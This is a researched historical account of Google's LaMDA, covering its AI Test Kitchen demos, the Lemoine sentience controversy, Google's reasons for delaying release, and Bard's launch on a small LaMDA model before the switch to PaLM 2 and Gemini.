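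Users could rate each reply as nice, offensive, off topic or untrue. Google said it would use the ratings to improve future products, and did not link them to users' accounts. The ratings could help Google find bad replies, but they were much less suited to showing what people might want from a chatbot, because no label covered whether a reply was useful.

### Two reporters try it

A BBC reporter got 30 minutes with the app around the time of its British launch. A Google employee held the phone, and the reporter was not allowed to record. The reporter's account, republished as The Financial Gazette's *Google offers glimpse of ultra-realistic chat tech*, describes asking LaMDA to imagine a planet made of marshmallow. LaMDA described a gentle "squish" underfoot and a "gooey, sticky pink" sky, then explained the pink with an equally fluent reply about candy floss. It also wrote a detailed list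 for starting a vegetable garden. When the reporter asked how to make a bomb, it replied "Sorry, not sure what to say, but anyways…" and went back to its subject. The reporter found it far more sophisticated than the chatbots on shopping and banking sites, and noted that it would not learn from its conversations with users, which Tay had done with bad results.

A writer for Gizmodo Australia signed up in the ordinary way and most liked the dog demo, in which LaMDA played a tennis ball. The writer tried several times to change the subject to cats but gave up, and the session ended after five or six messages. In another session, LaMDA kept saying it was a tennis ball but could not describe how grass felt, and the writer eventually got it to say it was a dog. In these short sessions, LaMDA was better at staying on topic than at staying in character.

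On 2 November 2022, four weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google previewed a second set of demos for AI Test Kitchen. 9to5Google's *AI Test Kitchen adding text-to-image demos as Google releases short stories* (2022) describes City Dreamer, for designing a city, and Wobble, for designing a monster. Both focused on generating images rather than on conversation. 9to5Google later reported that Google seemed to have scrapped the plan to release them, though some accounts treat the preview as a release. In May 2023 Google added MusicLM, a music generator, and dropped the LaMDA demos. It withdrew the mobile apps around the end of July 2023 and kept only the web version.

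### Blake Lemoine's claim

In June 2022, before the app opened to the public, The Washington Post reported that Google engineer Blake Lemoine believed LaMDA was sentient. He compared it to a child of seven or eight "that happens to know physics", according to a March 2023 Fortune article. He based his belief on conversations in which LaMDA described itself as a person with feelings and discussed religion, morality and Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Google put him on leave, said there was plenty of evidence against the claim, and fired him in July for disclosing confidential information.

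The transcripts were weak evidence that LaMDA was sentient. Curtis and Savulescu's *Is Google’s LaMDA conscious?* quotes an exchange in which Lemoine tells LaMDA what he assumes it would like people at Google to know about it. A model trained to give sensible, specific replies would probably go along with that, just as LaMDA spoke as Pluto or a tennis ball in other conversations. Marshall's *Google engineer says it has created sentient AI. Here's what we know* quotes the psychologist Gary Marcus, who called the idea of a sentient LaMDA "completely ridiculous". Max Kreminski, a computer scientist, noted that the network's parameters were probably fixed while it talked, and that its design lacked some capabilities associated with human consciousness. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was less certain, because there are no precise, agreed criteria for consciousness. That is a good reason not to be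 completely confident about any such system, but it does not make LaMDA's descriptions of itself more reliable. The LaMDA paper had warned five months earlier that people might attribute a personality to such systems, and that others could exploit this to deceive or manipulate them.

Lemoine told the Journal that Google had considered releasing a version of LaMDA at I/O in May 2022 but decided against it once his conclusions began causing controversy inside the company. Some later accounts repeat this as fact, but he is its only source. Even if he was right, Google still went ahead with a narrower release, announcing AI Test Kitchen that May and opening its waiting list a month after firing him.

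### Why Google waited

Safety is the reason best supported by evidence from the time. Google gave it publicly in January 2020, and Nemade says executives told the team the same thing, though they may have had other reasons too. Safety and reputation are hard to separate, because a chatbot that insults people harms them and its maker's reputation. Shazeer said in 2023 that large companies worry about launching products that can say anything, and weigh "how much you're risking versus how much you have to gain from it". Current and former employees told Kruppa and Schechner that years of controversy had made executives wary of what public demos could do to Google's reputation and its search advertising. Advertising brought in most of the nearly $283 billion in revenue that Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned in 2022.

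One former employee's account suggests that Google did consider harm to users before ChatGPT. The employee, unnamed in Fox Business' *Former Google employee*, said that after ChatGPT the reviews under the AI Principles shifted from how a model might affect users to what risk it posed to the business. However, this is a single source who was very critical of the company.

Accuracy was a real problem, but it can't explain every refusal. Even after tuning, about 27% of the LaMDA replies that made claims about the outside world on Google's difficult test had no authoritative source to support them. People who had used tools built on its technology said the tools sometimes recommended restaurants that did not exist. Elizabeth Reid, Google's vice president of search, compared such models to a child who makes up a plausible answer when they don't know the real one. This unreliability was a good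 reason to keep LaMDA out of Search and Assistant, where people expect correct answers, but a weaker reason to refuse a clearly labelled demo.

The same is true of the cost of running the model, which does not come up in the Journal's story. A rough calculation shows how large it could have been. Writing one token takes about two operations per parameter, so 16 candidate replies of 30 tokens each would need

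2 × 137.4 × 10⁹ × 16 × 30 ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁴ operations.

That is about one second of work for a TPU-v3 chip at its full speed of 123 trillion operations a second. If each of Assistant's 500 million monthly users had asked one question a day, Google would have needed about 6,200 chips running constantly at full speed, six times as many as it used to train LaMDA. It would have needed more in practice, because chips rarely reach full speed when generating text. Cost could therefore have been a serious obstacle to using LaMDA in Assistant, but a demo for a few thousand people would have been cheap.

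The suspicion that Google was protecting its search business comes mostly from later statements by rivals and opponents. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of Google's AI company DeepMind, worked on LaMDA before leaving to start a competitor. In *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, he said Google's leaders "weren't willing to undermine their existing revenue streams and business models". Years later, as head of Microsoft's AI division, he called LaMDA "ChatGPT before ChatGPT", according to ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’*. But this time, according to ITC.ua, he described a more even disagreement, in which about half of those involved were ready to launch and the others worried about safety as well as the effect on search.

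Pichai announced plans in 2021 to bring conversation into search, and Reid said that the company had been demonstrating search products with generated answers internally since early 2022. Google may still have worried about advertising, because it could add such answers gradually and on its own terms, but would lose that control if a separate chatbot drew people away from search.

In the US government's 2023 antitrust case against Google, the two sides disagreed about why the company had held back. Alba and Nylen (2023) reported that Google's executives said they had moved slowly because the technology was powerful and dangerous. The Justice Department argued that Google was far ahead but feared losing its search monopoly, and cited how quickly it introduced its own AI tools once Microsoft had entered the race. That speed suggests that much of the technology was ready and that Google's standards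 for release were flexible. Google said in early 2023 that it often reassessed those standards, and that it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. But the speed fits a concern for reputation just as well as a wish to protect search. Once millions of people were happily using a rival's flawed chatbot, it became less risky for Google to release its own and riskier to wait.

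## 2023: LaMDA as the first model behind Bard

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and called it a research preview. It gained a million users in five days and about a hundred million in two months, according to Bouchard, who writes about AI. On 1 February 2023 OpenAI began selling a version for $20 a month. At the time, anyone with an account could type any prompt into ChatGPT, but the public could use LaMDA only through AI Test Kitchen, which had a waiting list and three narrow demos.

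### Google's response

In December 2022 Grant and Metz reported in The New York Times that Google's management had declared a "code red", which they compared to pulling a fire alarm. A memo and an audio recording they had obtained showed that Pichai had upended the work of numerous groups to deal with ChatGPT. Staff from research, Trust and Safety and other departments moved to new AI products intended for a conference expected in May 2023. One executive described the effort as make or break for Google's future.

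Google also called in its co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had given up their executive jobs in 2019. Tabahriti's *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback* described their meetings with executives about AI strategy. According to another Times report, which Deccan Herald carried, a slide presentation from the time listed more than 20 new products for 2023 and a version of Google's search engine with chatbot features.

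Pichai later disputed part of this story. "I did not issue a code red," he told the podcast Hard Fork in *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT* (2023). He said he had brought the company's resources together because the technology had reached a turning point. He did not deny the reorganisation, so the dispute is mostly about the label. Casey Newton, one of the podcast's hosts, understood that many employees' bonuses and promotions now depended on AI goals.

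In the same interview, Pichai said that OpenAI's technical progress had not surprised him, because Google had followed GPT-2 and GPT-3 and knew how good the team was. But he had not expected people to like ChatGPT so much. He said Google had perhaps paid more attention to where such models went wrong, while users also saw their potential. The rating labels in AI Test Kitchen fit this explanation, since they had no option for marking a reply as useful.

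### A smaller LaMDA

Pichai announced Bard on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented a new version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. In *An important next step on our AI journey*, Pichai (2023) wrote that Google was opening Bard to "trusted testers" and would make it more widely available in the coming weeks. Bard ran on a "lightweight model version of LaMDA". He said this much smaller model needed significantly less computing power, so Google could offer it to more people and collect more feedback.

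A smaller version of LaMDA could have needed much less computing per reply. The 8-billion-parameter version, for instance, could have generated about 17 times as many replies on the same chips as the 137-billion-parameter version.

We can't determine the size of Bard's model from that example. Google gave no parameter count when it announced Bard or when it opened the service in March, and it does not appear to have published one since. Pichai told Hard Fork only that the model was "one of our smaller models". The three sizes in the LaMDA paper don't narrow it down much either, because Google's researchers had trained at least 13.

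The published scores of the largest LaMDA, such as the 73.2% of factual replies supported by an authoritative source, therefore don't apply to Bard. A smaller model would probably have scored lower with the same training, but Google had had a year to improve that training. Pichai wrote that Google would test Bard's replies for quality, safety and groundedness, the three aims of the LaMDA paper, but he gave no results.

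### The telescope error

Google illustrated the announcement with a short animation of Bard answering a question about which new discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope to tell a nine-year-old about, and also posted the animation on Twitter as an advertisement. Reuters was the first to report a mistake in it, in Coulter (2023), *Google AI chatbot Bard offers inaccurate information in company ad*.

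Bard listed three discoveries by the Webb telescope. Two were correct, according to *James Webb Telescope question costs Google $100 billion*: those about the small "green pea" galaxies and about galaxies that are 13 billion years old. The third claim, that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, was wrong. The Very Large Telescope in Chile took the first such picture in 2004, and astronomers confirmed in 2005 that it showed a planet, according to Fortune (2023), which cited NASA. The Webb telescope launched in 2021.

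On 8 February, the day Reuters published its story, Alphabet's shares fell by nearly 8%, from $108 to around $99 at midday, removing about $100 billion from the company's market value. Bard's error about the telescope was probably not the only cause. Microsoft had shown its new Bing the day before, and Google held an event in Paris that day that many viewers found underwhelming. Both gave investors reason to worry about Google's search business.

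Google failed to check a factual claim in its own advertisement for Bard, although a search would have exposed the error. One wrong answer is not enough to tell how often Bard made mistakes. Pichai wrote that Bard drew on information from the web, but he did not say whether it used the toolset from the LaMDA paper.

### How Bard worked at its opening

On 21 March 2023, Google began admitting people in the United States and Britain to Bard from a waiting list. For the first time, members of the public could talk to a LaMDA model about any subject, more than three years after Google introduced Meena.

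*Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023) described the service as an early experiment and a complement to Google Search. Its model was now a "lightweight and optimized version of LaMDA". Hsiao and Collins said the model did not always pick the most probable next word because doing so would not produce very creative replies, as Meena's developers had also found.

Bard often showed several drafts of a reply, and the user could choose one, ask for another attempt or ask a follow-up question. SecurityInfoWatch's *Google launches Bard, its answer to ChatGPT* reported three drafts per response. Jack Krawczyk, Bard's product lead, said that a single answer gave a "sense of authoritativeness" that was unwarranted given the model's limitations. Unlike Bard, the LaMDA described in the 2022 paper sent only its top-ranked candidate response.

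A "Google it" button suggested search queries and opened the results in a new tab so that users could check a reply. This left the checking to them, whereas the earlier LaMDA had used its toolset to correct drafts before users saw them. Hsiao and Collins described Bard as "a direct interface to an LLM" (large language model) and mentioned no such correction step.

Google also added several safeguards:

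- **Refusals.** In a demonstration for the press, Bard would not explain how to make a Molotov cocktail or how to spot signs of cancer. LaMDA's safety rules had also covered dangerous goods and medical claims.
- **Shorter conversations.** Google capped the number of exchanges to keep Bard helpful and on topic. Tom's Guide's *Google Bard just got smarter to fight ChatGPT* nevertheless reported that Bard had no turn limit like Bing's, so the cap may have been too high for its writers to notice.
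- **Attacks by staff.** Product experts and social scientists deliberately tried to make the model produce errors, unfair replies and harmful content. Manyika (2023), in *멈추지 않는 바드의 발전*, a post on Google's Korean blog, wrote that Google used their findings to keep improving Bard.
- **Warnings.** A notice told users that Bard was an experiment and would not always get everything right.

Hsiao and Collins included one of Bard's mistakes in their announcement. When asked for easy indoor plants, Bard had given the ZZ plant's scientific name as *Zamioculcas zamioculcas* instead of *Zamioculcas zamiifolia*. This introduction was more candid than the one in February, but the error was much less alarming than some that Google's employees had found.

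### What reviewers found

Kevin Roose, the other host of Hard Fork, called the early reaction to Bard "pretty lukewarm" and noticed far fewer people sharing conversations than after ChatGPT's release. Newton said that many people who tested Bard thoroughly were not sure it was as good.

Reviewers mostly compared Bard with Bing. Tom's Guide found Bard's level of detail impressive but worried about its factual errors. In *Google Bard AI hands-on*, Engadget considered Bard's drafts probably the biggest difference between it and Bing. The New York Times tested Bard in an article that appeared in the Oman Observer as *What Google Bard can do and what it can’t*, and also found that it often got facts wrong and sometimes made up information without warning.

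Bard was better than Bing's chatbot at avoiding disturbing conversations. Bing's chatbot had compared one Associated Press reporter to Hitler and tried to persuade a New York Times reporter to leave his wife. An Associated Press review of 27 March, published by Fortune (2023), found no similar behavior in a long conversation with Bard and described it as deliberately tame most of the time. The closest it came was in one of three drafts of a Shakespearean sonnet, which declared its love for the reader.

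These reviews were impressions from a few conversations. They also compared the new Bing, which ran on GPT-4, OpenAI's most capable model at the time, with Bard, which ran on one of Google's smaller models. Pichai told Hard Fork that Google had put a "souped-up Civic" into a race with more powerful cars, and that he was surprised at how well Bard handled many kinds of question. He thought such chatbots worked best for suggesting ideas and for subjects that users knew well enough to spot mistakes.

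Google did not offer coding as a feature of the first version of Bard, although the version of LaMDA described in the 2022 paper could write simple functions. Pichai said that many people were already asking Bard for programming examples, and promised that it would be able to write code soon.

### Objections inside Google

Google asked employees to test Bard before its launch, and some criticized it harshly, according to *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg report republished by Insurance Journal. Bloomberg interviewed 18 current and former workers and reviewed internal documents. One employee called Bard "a pathological liar" and another called it "cringe-worthy". One tester reported that its advice on how to land a plane would regularly have led to a crash, and another wrote that its answers about scuba diving could cause serious injury or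 death.

In February an employee wrote in an internal message, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch". Nearly 7,000 people viewed it, and many agreed that Bard contradicted itself or made serious errors on simple factual questions. These examples show that Google knew about dangerous mistakes before it released Bard to the public. They cannot be used to estimate how often Bard made mistakes, because testers are more likely to share bad replies than ordinary ones.

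Google had also begun to change its standards for release. It scored products on several kinds of readiness and still required 100% on some, such as child safety. In December 2022 Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told her team that fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, might not have to reach 99%, and suggested that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for a launch. According to employees, Google's leaders had decided that the public might forgive a product's faults if the company called it an experiment.

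In March, members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation concluding that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter said Gennai overruled it. Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited experimental launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers.

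Some Google employees thought that the company had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors. Gaurav Nemade, the former product manager for Meena, welcomed some effects of the pressure from OpenAI. Another former employee said that before the code red, Google's most advanced models were so hard for its engineers to access that they often tried out ideas on other companies' models first.

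### How long LaMDA lasted

Google started to move away from LaMDA ten days after Bard opened. "We clearly have more capable models," Pichai said in the Hard Fork interview, released on 31 March. He said that Google would soon upgrade Bard to some of its PaLM models, perhaps by the time the interview came out, and that they would be better at reasoning, coding and maths. Google had described PaLM in 2022, and its largest version had solved about four times as many grade-school maths problems as the largest LaMDA.

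Pichai said he had not wanted to release a more capable model before Google was sure it could handle it well. Cost was probably another reason. The Decoder noted that smaller models are cheaper to run, which matters when a company might receive hundreds of millions or even billions of queries a day. Krawczyk also wrote that Google was always balancing Bard's new capabilities against efficiency.

It isn't clear how much of LaMDA remained in Bard after 31 March. PC Watch's *論理や数学の能力向上など、Google Bardの性能改善を予告* (2023) reproduced posts from that day in which Krawczyk announced that Google had improved Bard's maths and logic by "incorporating some of the advances" from PaLM. That could mean a new model, a combination of models or only a better training method. The Decoder took Pichai's words to mean that Bard now ran on PaLM models, while 9to5Google wrote that Google was incorporating PaLM into a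 service that had used LaMDA until then. Bard's first public update log, which BGR described in April, listed better maths and logic and more search suggestions under the "Google it" button.

Google had finished moving Bard from LaMDA to PaLM 2 by 10 May 2023. Hsiao (2023), in *What's ahead for Bard*, wrote that Google had "recently moved" Bard to PaLM 2, "a far more capable large language model". Tom's Hardware, in *Google Announces New Bard Features, Drops Waitlist, Integrates With Workspace*, reported that PaLM 2 "fully" powered Bard. Google also ended the waiting list and opened Bard in more than 180 countries and territories.

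| Date | What changed | Model behind the service |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February 2023 | Trusted testers get access to Bard | Small LaMDA |
| 21 March 2023 | Waiting list opens in the US and Britain | Small LaMDA |
| 31 March 2023 | Maths and logic improve | LaMDA, PaLM or a mixture |
| By 10 May 2023 | Bard opens in over 180 countries and territories | PaLM 2 |
| 6 December 2023 | Google begins using Gemini in Bard | Gemini Pro |
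| 8 February 2024 | Google renames Bard Gemini | Gemini |

LaMDA was in public use in Bard for between ten days and just over seven weeks. It was ten days if PaLM replaced LaMDA on 31 March, and just over seven weeks if LaMDA stayed until Google announced the move to PaLM 2. The longer figure is slightly too high, because Google had already made the move when it announced it. Throughout this period, people had to be admitted from a waiting list to use Bard, so the version that most people tried never ran on LaMDA.

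The date of a comparison between Bard and ChatGPT determines which Google model it tested. Tests between 21 and 30 March 2023 measured LaMDA, and tests after 10 May measured PaLM 2 or Gemini. For tests in between, the model is uncertain. Dates also matter when attributing Bard's features to LaMDA. Google added coding in April and let users include images in prompts after the move to PaLM 2. In September 2023, Google added connections to its other products and a button for checking replies against search results.

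At Google's conference in May, Hsiao said the company had launched Bard on a lightweight model "to get feedback and iterate", VentureBeat reported. Google did learn from the launch what people wanted, including help with code. But the public first judged Google's chatbot technology by a model the company already knew was far from its best.

### Google and OpenAI in late 2026

Google has since recovered much of the ground it lost, although ChatGPT still has more users. In December 2025 OpenAI declared its own "code red" as Google's Gemini 3 gained on ChatGPT, Fortune (2025) reported. Gemini's newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, came out in September 2026. Google had announced on 11 August that the Gemini app had more than one billion monthly users, a mark that ChatGPT had passed about ten weeks earlier, according to 林 (2026), in *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半*. By July ChatGPT had a billion weekly users,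 which is harder to reach than a billion monthly users. In October 2026 ChatGPT received 55.7% of visits to generative AI websites, according to the web analytics company Similarweb. Gemini received 24.2%, up from 13.6% a year earlier but down from about 27.8% in May, and Anthropic's Claude was third with 11.5%. These figures probably understate Google's position, because they leave out phone apps and the AI features in Google Search, where AI Mode alone has more than a billion monthly users.
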